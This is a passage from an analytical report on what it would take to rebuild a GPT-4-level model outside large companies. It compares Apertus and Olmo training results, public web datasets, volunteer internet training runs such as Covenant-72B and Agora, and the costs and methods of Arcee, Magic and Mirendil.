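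The consent rule and the decision to cover 1,811 languages are the obvious possible explanations for Apertus's lower scores. The smaller models can be used to test both together. *UberWeb* (2026) gives 15 trillion tokens and 7.2e23 FLOP for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the same formula gives the same result for Apertus 8B. In Hernández-Cano and colleagues' own tests, Apertus 8B scores 61.6 on MMLU and Llama 3.1 8B scores 63.4. At this size, the data rules and extra languages together lower the score by about two points. At 70 billion parameters, the gap is almost eleven points, with Apertus at 65.2 and Llama at 75.9.

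Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama's score by 12.5 points but Apertus's by only 3.6. On ARC, a test of school science, the larger Apertus model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Both Apertus models had the same data rules and languages, so something else must have limited the larger one.

The team mainly suspects the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training, and the model then improves noticeably. Apertus 8B improved at that stage, but the 70B model hardly changed, which would be expected if its learning rate had been too low all along. The 70B model's peak rate was one eleventh of the 8B model's. Ai2, by contrast, used a higher peak rate for its 32-billion-parameter model than for its 7-billion one, though the comparison is loose because the two teams used different methods for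 adjusting the weights. The Swiss team had a tight schedule and could not try other values at full size, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the results better than the other explanations.

Apertus is weak at programming and maths in both sizes. The 8B model scores 21.6 on HumanEval in Ai2's tests, against 40.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of training text probably explains much of this weakness. For the first 9 trillion tokens, code made up less than 3% of the collection Apertus trained on, and dedicated maths text about 0.4%. A better selection can help a lot. Olmo 3 more than doubled Olmo 2's HumanEval score with the same size, a similar design and slightly less compute. In exchange, it lost a little general knowledge, and its score on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy fell from 79.1 to 75.3.

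Apertus had plenty of English text despite covering many languages. About 60% of its training text, or 9 trillion tokens, was English or code, which is more than the total used to train Olmo 3. The multilingual text also helped on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, where Apertus 70B scores 57.0 and Olmo 2 32B scores 50.6. Llama 3.1 70B is ahead of both with 64.1.

The architecture is probably not the cause. When the Swiss team trained a 7-billion-parameter model of its own design on Olmo 2's training text, the model reached the same training error as Ai2's with 30% fewer tokens. That test covered only the first 80 billion tokens, and any advantage that remained at full scale was too small to make up for the other problems.

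Post-training then widened the gap. Apertus had no reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is a large part of why its finished version scores 36.2 on MATH while Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2. The licence rules lowered scores at this stage too. In a trial on the 8B model, removing post-training data with unsuitable licences lowered the average over 13 benchmarks by 5.8%. The score on a strict version of MMLU fell by half, from 51.3 to 25.3. The score on a more lenient version fell much less, so some of the loss was probably in how the model wrote its answers rather than in its knowledge.

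Alibaba got far better results than Apertus from almost the same amount of compute. Its Qwen3-32B used about 6.9e24 FLOP, assuming it was trained on the 36 trillion tokens that *UberWeb* lists for the smaller Qwen3 models. It scores 88.8 on MMLU and 67.3 on GPQA. Olmo 3.1 Think comes close with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on how much distillation can help, because distillation was only one part of Ai2's pipeline. Epoch AI also overstates Olmo 3's performance when it writes that the model outperformed the best open models of its size. Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap to Qwen3, and Olmo is still ten points behind it on GPQA.

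Apertus was its team's first model at such a scale, while Ai2 was improving on a model it had already built. A public laboratory trying to rebuild GPT-4 should probably plan for at least two large training runs or closely copy a published recipe, including its settings.

### Is there enough public text?

Almost all the web text in both projects originally comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web and lets anyone download the copies. These are full of duplicates, advertising and spam, so the main work is choosing what to keep.

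| Dataset | Tokens | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 9 trillion, of which 5.9 trillion in the training mix | web pages, academic PDFs and code |
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.8 trillion, or 1.2 trillion in a stricter version | English pages that a classifier rates as educational |
| FineWeb-HQ | 4.1 trillion | the third of English pages rated most structured and rich in knowledge |
| FineWeb-2, filtered | 3.6 trillion | pages in 1,811 languages |
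| DCLM-Edu | 1.6 trillion | another English web collection, rated as in FineWeb-Edu |
| Common Pile, code part | 0.07 trillion | permissively licensed code with educational ratings |

Ai2 made Dolma 3. FineWeb comes from Hugging Face, a company, but the data is free. All the sizes except Dolma 3's are for the versions the Apertus team used. The English collections overlap heavily, so their sizes cannot be added up.

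To make Dolma 3, Ai2 wrote software that finds duplicates across trillions of tokens, and used a text-recognition model to turn scientific PDFs into plain text. It also repeated the best documents several times in the training mix. The Swiss team compared several collections by finishing the training of a small model on each. DCLM-Edu gave the best results, but the differences were small, with an average accuracy of 45.4% against 44.7% for the ordinary mix.

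There is clearly enough text for a training run of the necessary size, but it is less certain that the public web contains enough knowledge. The base models of Olmo 2, Olmo 3, K2-V2 and Stanford's similarly open Marin all average between 76 and 77 on MMLU in Ai2's tests, even though K2-V2 has more than twice as many parameters as the others. Company models of comparable size score between 77 and 85, and most reach at least 80. All groups that rely on public text seem to run into the same limit.

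But the companies' lead may come partly from training on exam-like questions. Qwen2.5 32B averages 84 on MMLU but only 74.0 on the Jeopardy questions, below Marin's 80.5 and Olmo 2's 79.1. If Alibaba's private text contained more knowledge, its model should score higher on both. Llama 3.1 70B beats the fully open models on both by about three points each, so the companies may still have a small real lead.

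Public text seems to be enough to bring a model that reasons before it answers to GPT-4's level, since Olmo 3.1 reached that level using public text and model-written examples. Nobody has yet shown that public text is enough for a model that answers immediately.

Licences could still cause problems, because the copyright in most pages of a downloadable web collection belongs to whoever wrote them. Judging by Apertus 8B, honouring website owners' objections reduces a model's quality only slightly. Allowing only openly licensed text would leave a group with far less material, and neither project tested how good a model trained only on such text could be.

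## Volunteers training over the internet

Ai2 and the Swiss universities each trained on a single cluster, where fast cables linked thousands of chips. Volunteers' machines are in different places, linked by ordinary internet connections. Since 2023 researchers have largely solved the communication problem this causes, and by early 2026 a network open to strangers had trained a model with 72 billion parameters. The model is still far below GPT-4's level, and the training ran on data-centre servers, not home computers.

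### Why ordinary training needs one building

The simplest way to train one model on many machines is to give each machine a full copy of the model and different text. At every step, each machine calculates a gradient, the set of numbers that describes how each parameter should change. The machines then average their gradients and make the same update. None of them can start the next step until it has the average.

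With 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient takes up 140 gigabytes. The usual averaging method makes each machine send about twice that, so

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ upload speed

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. The last column of the table assumes 186,000 steps, about as many as in the largest internet run described below.

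| Connection | Upload speed | Exchange at each step | All exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 60 Mb/s | 10.4 hours | 220 years |
| Fast office line | 1 Gb/s | 37 minutes | 13 years |
| Data-centre network | 3.2 Tb/s | 0.7 seconds | 36 hours |

Memory is another obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores gradients and running averages alongside the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, while a good gaming card has only 24 to 32 gigabytes.

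### Many local steps and a rare exchange

Most internet training builds on a method from Google DeepMind, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced for groups of chips with poor connections between them. It works in rounds:

1. Every group starts from the same weights.
2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own text.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
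4. The groups exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

In its simplest form, the outer update is

new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average difference

where α sets the size of the update. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, which means that it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. With eight groups, Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data.

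Later results are less favourable, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates from the figures in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that using eight groups instead of one is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, using 10,000 groups would be like dividing it by six, though nobody has tested close to that many.

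Developers also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 30 local steps per round. The software divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32. At that rate, one update for a model with 72.7 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. The sender keeps what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so small changes that persist eventually get sent.

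Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, with each contributor limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are inconsistent. At those limits, uploading a 2-gigabyte update would take 145 seconds, downloading the updates of 19 other contributors would take about ten minutes, and machines would have spent over a third of their time waiting. The contributors presumably had much faster connections.

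None of this solves the memory problem, since every group still holds a full copy of the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) splits the model instead. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the machine with the next ones. Without compression, each batch would require sending 671 megabits at each handoff. Restricting the results to a small set of shared directions reduces this traffic about a hundredfold. Larger models suit this approach better, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation between transfers.

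### Machines that leave, fail or cheat

The organisers of INTELLECT-1, the first of the large runs, admitted only contributors they had approved. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes how, when a new machine joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current weights from one of them. Every machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any that sent none for six seconds. Training worked well when the number of machines changed gradually, but when four of twelve dropped out together, the team went back to a saved version of the model.

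Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, so the project needed protection against contributors who sent in useless work. A checking program called Gauntlet measures the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a contributor's update. It deducts points if the update helps more on other text than on the text assigned to that contributor, because the contributor probably copied somebody else's work. The software also rescales updates so that an unusually large one cannot dominate the average.

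On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates and 16.9 of those updates were used. The surplus let others quickly replace anyone who left, but about 30% of the submitted work went unused. Gauntlet should catch idle contributors and crude sabotage. It would probably miss a contributor who trained a hidden flaw into the model without changing its average error.

Agora had even more turnover, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. A central service checks each new machine's memory, connection and software before assigning it to the part of the model that most needs help. In trials with smaller models, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging. Training can therefore continue without any particular contributor, but somebody still has to run the central service.

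### The largest runs

Volunteers had trained smaller models this way before the newer, much larger runs. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that used consumer hardware to finish a job in 22 days that would have taken eight V100 chips more than three months.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
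| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6e22 | 4.8e23 | 2.6e22 |
| Machines | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | about 17 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 330 over the whole run, mostly with consumer cards |
| Duration | 42 days | 3 to 5 months | 40 days |

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B with Agora. The duration for Covenant-72B is an estimate. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a post by the organisers, gives the start date as 12 September 2025, and TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* had reported by 9 February 2026 that pretraining was complete. The run's 6,190 rounds, at about 21 minutes each, must have taken at least 91 days.

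Neither of the two models with published results in the next table is close to GPT-4. The scores are for the versions with post-training.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, March 2023 | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| MATH | 42.5 | not reported | 26.3 |
| GPQA | about 36 | 28.3 | not reported |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 38.6 | 63.9 |

INTELLECT-1's scores reflect some help from a stronger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose predictions its developers used in post-training. They could not have done this after a full removal. Before post-training, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU.

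Covenant-72B compares better with older company models. Before post-training, it scored 67.1 on MMLU in its developers' tests, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out four months after GPT-4. Covenant AI used a little over half as much training compute as Meta, but its web text was probably better, so the result doesn't rule out some loss of quality from training over the internet. In *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024.

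Nous Research, another company, trained the 40-billion-parameter Consilience model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.9e23 FLOP. Its Psyche network exchanges updates at every step but compresses them heavily. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* reports that an early test of the method cut the data exchanged from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes. Lidin and colleagues measured 24.2 on MMLU for a Consilience checkpoint, about what guessing would give. They were testing a competitor and had to run its model on different software, so the exact score may be unreliable. Still, Nous Research itself presents the run mainly as a demonstration, and in *The Next Phase of Psyche* it announces several new models and a move "from provability to performance".

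0G Labs (2026), a company that sells blockchain services, claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. A large model may have had very little training, so size alone is weak evidence of ability. The company announced a public retraining in March 2026.

### Who organised the runs and whose chips they used

Companies organised all of these runs, so none counts as a non-corporate rebuild, though Covenant AI's paper has two co-authors from Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

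Most contributors also had larger machines than the word "volunteer" suggests. INTELLECT-1 used servers in up to eight data centres. Its 30 contributors included the companies Hugging Face, Arcee AI and Hyperbolic, and many individuals who used pseudonyms. Covenant-72B needed even larger servers, because its training required 1.2 terabytes of memory, slightly less than eight B200 GPUs have. Its contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network.

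Soon after the model's release, The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Samuel Dare, accused one of the network's co-founders of trying to regain control over the project. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described plans for a far larger run on the same part of the network, without the people who had built it. A year-long rebuild would have to survive disputes like this.

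Pluralis-8B comes closest to the usual idea of volunteers training a model over the internet, but the company ran some of the machines. Training required connections of 200 megabits per second, over three times Epoch's figure for a typical home upload speed. The whole network computed about as fast as 22 H100s at 40% utilisation.

### Reinforcement learning on a borrowed model

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining. Most of the work is having the model attempt problems, which machines can do independently, sending back only text. They can also use weights a few steps out of date, so slow downloads need not hold up training.

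Prime Intellect used this approach for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts and used four times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights. But the project started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained. Its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, also started from an existing open-weight model, and Prime Intellect trained it in one place.

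Neither project could rebuild a model under full removal, because the models they started from would be gone. The method could still help once a university or institute had pretrained a new model. Olmo reached GPT-4's level on broad knowledge only with the help of long reasoning, and volunteers could supply much of the computation for training a model to reason that way.

### How long the largest network would need

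During the Covenant run, contributors processed about 200 million tokens per round, or roughly 7e16 operations per second. Epoch AI's estimate is 9e17, but that exceeds the theoretical peak of 20 machines with eight B200s each, so the lower figure seems more reliable. If the run took five months rather than three, it averaged about 3.7e16 operations per second over the whole period.

| Compute for the rebuild (FLOP) | At 7e16 per second | At 3.7e16 per second |
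|---|---|---|
| 3e23 | 50 days | 94 days |
| 1e24 | 165 days | 313 days |
| 3e24 | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.1e25, the estimate for GPT-4 itself | 9.5 years | 18 years |

The first three rows cover the range estimated above for late 2026. Covenant-72B already used more than the lowest figure and reached only 67 on MMLU, so 50 days is too optimistic for a network that works the same way. The team trained almost entirely on general web text and used selected material only for about the last 1% of the tokens. That final phase raised MMLU from 62.5 to 67.1, which suggests that a better mix from the start would have helped.

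A mixture-of-experts design would save computation, but it is poorly suited to this kind of network because memory use and update size depend on all the parameters, not just the active ones. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes of memory per copy, or about 60 B200s, and its updates would be nine times as large as Covenant's. Researchers have tried placing different experts on different machines, but not yet at this scale. With an ordinary design, a reasonable guess is that training alone would take a network of Covenant's size a year.

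A larger network would be faster, and Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent building one. It calculates that stronger compression alone would have let INTELLECT-1's organisers train with about 64 times as much compute. That would be 3.8e24 FLOP, above the top of the range for GPT-4's level.

Finding enough machines is harder. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached 2.43e18 operations per second. That speed would give 2.1e25 FLOP, the full estimate for GPT-4, in 100 days, and 1e24 FLOP in five days. The comparison is rough, because protein simulations split into independent jobs and the cards would lose much of their speed in training. But even a tenth of that speed would give 1e24 FLOP in 48 days.

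Epoch AI also compares internet training networks to Bitcoin, whose infrastructure is worth about $30 billion. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them. From the two cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The computation they use has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but from a very small base and mostly with company money.

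### Pooled machines or pooled money

Gaming cards use much more electricity than data-centre chips for the same amount of training. An RTX 5090 peaks at about 2.1e14 operations per second, and a computer with one might draw 700 watts. The Agora run achieved about 22% utilisation. At that rate, 1e24 FLOP would take 6.1 million card-hours and 4.3 gigawatt-hours. H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 0.9 gigawatt-hours, including cooling.

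The electricity for the gaming cards would cost about $640,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and $1.3 million at 30 cents. Renting H100s for the same job would cost $1.4 million, including power, cooling and the chips. People paying 30 cents would therefore save little by using their own cards.

Brukhman (2026) points out in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that people who pool their devices have already paid for them and don't need a cooling plant. This is a fair argument for pooling among existing owners with cheap power, but not for anyone who would have to buy a card. Finishing in 90 days would take about 2,800 cards running nonstop, which would cost roughly $5.6 million new at $2,000 each. If 2,800 owners each gave about $500 instead, they could rent 1,000 H100s and finish in a month with ordinary software. But many people who would leave a computer running might not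 give $500, so pooling could still attract resources that a fundraiser would miss.

The case for pooling is weaker when contributors bring data-centre chips. At the $2.90 per B200-hour that Vergnes paid, the machines whose updates counted in the Covenant run would have cost about $860,000. Including every machine that submitted updates raises the total to about $1.2 million. The same computation would cost about $670,000 on H100s rented in one place.

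A large donation can avoid these problems, as a smaller one did for EleutherAI. In September 2026 the open research project Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives a budget of 18 trillion tokens and about 2.5e24 FLOP. That is five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Marin expects pretraining to take about three months and finish on 1 December.

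## Small companies with small teams: Arcee, Magic and Mirendil

In 2026 three small American companies published accounts of training large models from scratch for $20 million or less. A non-corporate group can learn from their team sizes, timelines and costs because it would have much the same work to do to train a similar model. But it could not count on having the companies' advantages. All three had venture capital, Mirendil's staff came from the leading AI laboratories, and Magic's savings depend on methods it keeps secret.

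| | Arcee | Magic | Mirendil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trinity Large | a series of base models | Mirendil-Base |
| Cost, according to the company | about $20 million | about $0.5 million for one run, $4 million for the largest | under $10 million |
| Time, according to the company | 33 days of pretraining | nearly two years of development | three and a half months for the whole project |
| Independent check | none of the cost, but anyone can test the weights | only of the rival models' results | none reported |

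### Trinity Large: 33 days on new chips

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens. The compute formula gives

6 × 13 billion active parameters × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 1.3e24 FLOP

This is slightly more than Ai2 used for Olmo 3 and close to the working figure of 1e24 for GPT-4's level. Prime Intellect, which organised INTELLECT-1, managed the chips and supplied engineers for Arcee, and DatologyAI prepared the text.

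According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, Arcee reported 33 days of pretraining on 2,048 B300s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time, and a price of roughly $20 million. The article doesn't explain what the price covers, but it must include more than the final run, which took 1.6 million chip-hours and would cost $4.7 million at the $2.90 an hour that Vergnes paid for slightly older B200s. The other $15 million may have gone to failed starts, two smaller models, data, post-training and salaries. The whole project would then have cost about four times as much as its final run, which is within the range of two to five times that Cottier used for GPT-3.

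The run was also slow for such fast chips. Each B300 averaged about 2.3e14 operations per second, around a tenth of its theoretical 16-bit speed and less than the 3.4e14 that DeepSeek got from each of its older H800s. At DeepSeek's speed, 1,000 H800s would have finished Trinity in 45 days. A model that uses so few of its experts for each token is hard to run efficiently, and the B300s were so new that they often failed until Nvidia improved the firmware. Early versions of the training software did not fully support them, and some later versions ran slower, so the engineers had to search daily releases for one that worked. A public laboratory with a two-year-old cluster may therefore be less disadvantaged than one would expect from the chips' specifications.

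### Six repairs at once

The first attempts to train Trinity Large failed. The model improved normally for a while, but then it began sending more and more of the text to the same experts. Some experts collapsed, and both the training error and the test scores stopped improving. The engineers followed the problem with a measure called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (tokens sent to the busiest expert − average per expert) ÷ average per expert

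It stayed steady for a time and then shot up. Lowering the learning rate and two other small changes each helped temporarily. With little time left on the cluster, the team made six changes together:

- a new way of balancing the load between experts
- a return from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers
- a penalty, called z-loss, to keep the model's raw output scores from growing too large
- a small penalty for uneven use of experts within a single stretch of text
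- six ordinary layers at the start of the model instead of three, before the layers with experts
- a block on using one document to predict the text of an unrelated one in the same batch

The new balancing method changes the one DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek raised or lowered an expert's selection score by the same amount whether the expert was slightly or badly out of balance, so the scores could never quite settle. Arcee made the step depend on the size of the imbalance:

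step = 0.0005 × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) ÷ average load)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, which keeps every step smaller than 0.0005. An expert with 10% too few tokens gets about a fifth of the maximum step, and one with no tokens gets nearly all of it. The software also averages each step with earlier ones to reduce noise.

After the six changes, the run finished without any sudden jumps in the training error. The Decoder names the old balancing method as the root cause, but Sirovatka and colleagues only suspect it. They had no time to test the changes separately, and DeepSeek-V3, with just as many experts per layer, trained smoothly with fixed steps. One of the six changes, the z-loss penalty, cannot have stabilized the run at the start, because a bug had set it to zero. The team noticed later and added the penalty partway through, at a hundredth of the planned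 strength, because larger values destabilized the model.

A non-corporate group would probably hit similar problems, and it would keep paying for any rented cluster while its engineers looked for the fault. Arcee could afford several false starts. A university with a fixed allocation on a supercomputer might have used it up before the run that worked. But a later group can copy all six changes from the report, which will save time even if half of them turn out to be unnecessary.

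### Rewritten text and the comparison with GPT-4

DatologyAI used language models to generate over 8 trillion tokens of the training material. About 6.5 trillion were web pages rewritten in other forms, such as questions and answers or textbook prose. About 1 trillion were rewritten pages in other languages, and 0.8 trillion were code. Trinity was probably trained on closer to 7 trillion of these tokens, because Arcee drew the 17 trillion it used from a larger mix of 20 trillion. The Decoder, however, counts all 8 trillion among the 17 trillion.

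Rewriting on this scale need not take much compute. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters could write 8 trillion tokens with 1.3e23 FLOP, a tenth of Trinity's training compute. Processing the original text would take additional compute. The rewriting model can be much weaker than the one being trained because the facts are already in the source page. For post-training, however, Arcee used instructions written by stronger models.

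| Benchmark | GPT-4, March 2023 | Trinity Large Base | Trinity Large Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| GPQA | about 36 | 43.9 | 63.3 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 65.2 | not reported |
| HellaSwag | 95.3 | 90.1 | not reported |
| Winogrande | 87.5 | 80.8 | not reported |

The Trinity scores come from Arcee's own tests, and the MATH score is for a sample of 500 problems. Preview, which is the base model after a short round of post-training, scores higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, apparently without long reasoning. None of the non-corporate models discussed above has done that. Preview scores 24.4 on AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, while a later version that does reason at length scores 96.3, which suggests that Preview does not. Trinity is probably GPT-4-class, although the base model is five to seven points behind GPT-4 on the two common-sense tests and Arcee reported no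 HumanEval score.

Olmo 3's base model averaged only about 77 on MMLU with nearly the same training compute, though Ai2 and Arcee did not test in exactly the same way. Trinity has over twelve times as many parameters to store facts in, which may matter as much as the rewritten text. If so, a mixture-of-experts design would let a group get past the level where the fully open models seem to be stuck without using much more training compute, provided the group can keep the model stable.

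### Magic's fifty-fold saving

Magic, which develops models for programming and AI research, claims in *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run used 1.6e23 FLOP, around half of GPT-3's compute, and cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and beat every open-weight base model that Magic tested.

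"Matching" here means predicting text equally well, which Magic measures in bits per byte, where lower is better. Ai2 used this measure for the answers to test questions, while Magic applies it to whole documents. At 0.202 bits per byte, the model gives each byte of the actual text a probability of about 87% on average. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens of different lengths.

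| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, about 1e23 FLOP | Magic, about 1e24 FLOP | Claimed saving over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48-fold |
| Recent research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45-fold |
| Solutions to maths problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127-fold |

Magic calculated the last column by fitting a curve through its own runs, finding the compute at which the curve reaches DeepSeek's result, and dividing DeepSeek's compute by that. This method turns small differences in prediction into large differences in compute. On private code, Magic's result improved from 0.222 to 0.202 when compute rose tenfold, and only to 0.194 with the next tenfold increase. Anything about the test that favours Magic's model by 4 to 9% could therefore look like a tenfold saving in compute.

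The tests could favour Magic in several ways. Magic concentrated on code and AI research and gave low priority to topics such as local news and facts about well-known people. DeepSeek's model has to cover those too, so testing both on Magic's specialities makes Magic look more efficient than it is overall. Among research papers, the claimed saving over DeepSeek is 120-fold in computer science but 21-fold in mathematics. Some of the test code was Magic's own, and although the company removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, this does not remove similarities of style. Another company's model, Kimi K3, wrote the maths solutions, so training on more text of that kind would help a model predict them. On that test, the saving over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is only 15-fold.

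Magic took some care over the comparison. It found faults in the software it used to run the rival models, and asked another company, Fireworks, to verify those models' results. But nobody outside Magic has reported checking Magic's own models. The post also cites recent gains by large laboratories. By its figures, Kimi K3 and a model from Meta are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2, while Magic claims to be 31 to 58 times as efficient as Kimi K2 on the three tests in the table.

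Even a perfect bits-per-byte result wouldn't show whether a model can follow instructions, hold a conversation or work through a problem, which is much of what people wanted from GPT-4. OPT-175B showed the risk of judging a copy by a few numbers. A specialised model might also do badly on the law and history questions in MMLU.

With a public recipe as efficient as Magic claims its own is, 1,000 H100s could finish the run in less than five days, but non-corporate groups have no such recipe. Magic attributes its savings to tens of changes in the model's architecture, the training objective, the data and the method for adjusting the weights, but doesn't give enough detail to reproduce them. Thirty changes that each raised efficiency by 14% would together raise it about 50-fold. Rebuilders would have to find such changes themselves. After a small model in late 2024, Magic's early attempts to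 scale up kept failing, and it found that many tricks from the GPT-2 speedruns did not help large models.

Magic's result should not lower the estimate of 3e23 to 3e24 FLOP, because the removal scenarios leave published methods in place and Magic's method is unpublished. The result is a reason to expect the estimate to fall if Magic or someone else publishes a comparable method.

### Mirendil: one researcher and many agents

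Mirendil claims to have saved labour instead. In its November funding announcement, Mirendil (2026) says that one researcher, working with AI agents, pretrained a coding model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. The agents are language models that can write and run programs by themselves. The company first described the project in an October post. No outsider has reported verifying any part of it.

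*什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the most detailed account of that post. The researcher and the agents started with no existing training framework or inherited code. They used general libraries such as PyTorch and looked at popular open-source projects as examples. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and tracked down errors. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and made corrections when needed.

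The sum of under $10 million probably includes the final run, since Mirendil describes it as the cost of the compute used to pretrain the model. 凤凰网's breakdown includes the agents' use of language models, data processing and all the research experiments, but has no separate entry for the final run. Either reading is plausible, because at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $10 million buys about 7e24 FLOP, enough for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's and as much again for experiments. The sum presumably excludes the researcher's salary and two larger models that Mirendil was still training in October. Mirendil says only that Mirendil-Base has between 100 and 500 billion parameters, which is too wide a range for a useful estimate of the training compute.

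Mirendil used only public data, including ordinary web pages and code from GitHub. It reports that it bought no data, generated no synthetic text and did no distillation. This makes the project more relevant to a full removal than Trinity or Olmo, but not completely relevant, because recent public code and web pages contain a lot of model-written text, and the agents applied the knowledge of strong existing models to every decision about the code. Whether a rebuilder would still have such agents depends on what the removal takes away.

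The evidence for Mirendil-Base's quality is narrow. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that Mirendil tested how well the model predicts code from seven outside repositories that were not in its training data. Its average error was 0.222, worse than Kimi K3's 0.193 but better than GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron. 凤凰网 points out that post-training usually makes a model worse at this kind of prediction. Kimi K3 had been post-trained and still had the lowest error, so its real lead is probably larger. These results don't show whether Mirendil-Base has GPT-4's general knowledge. The company has since post-trained it into a model called Fern, but *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) still listed access as "coming soon" on 13 November.

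The "one researcher" also had a lot of help. Mirendil has about 20 employees, all from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. One founder, Harsh Mehta, built the first version of Anthropic's internal system for automating AI research. Mirendil runs its own work on Lor, an agent platform that can run hundreds of agents for days and that also took work to build. The company had raised $200 million by June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026), so a failed run would not have ended the project.

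The 凤凰网 article concludes that the barrier has hardly come down, because most small teams cannot find $10 million and few engineers could direct agents through such a project. This seems right for volunteers but too pessimistic for institutes. Ai2 or a national laboratory can spend that much and employs people who have trained large models. Nobody has shown, however, that a group outside Mirendil can get the same result from agents.

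### How many people a training run needs

Hundreds of people worked on the original GPT-4. In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded conversation about training GPT-4.5, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked how small a team could now rebuild GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's training, answered that it would probably take five to ten people, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI engineers say they can rebuild GPT-4 from scratch*.

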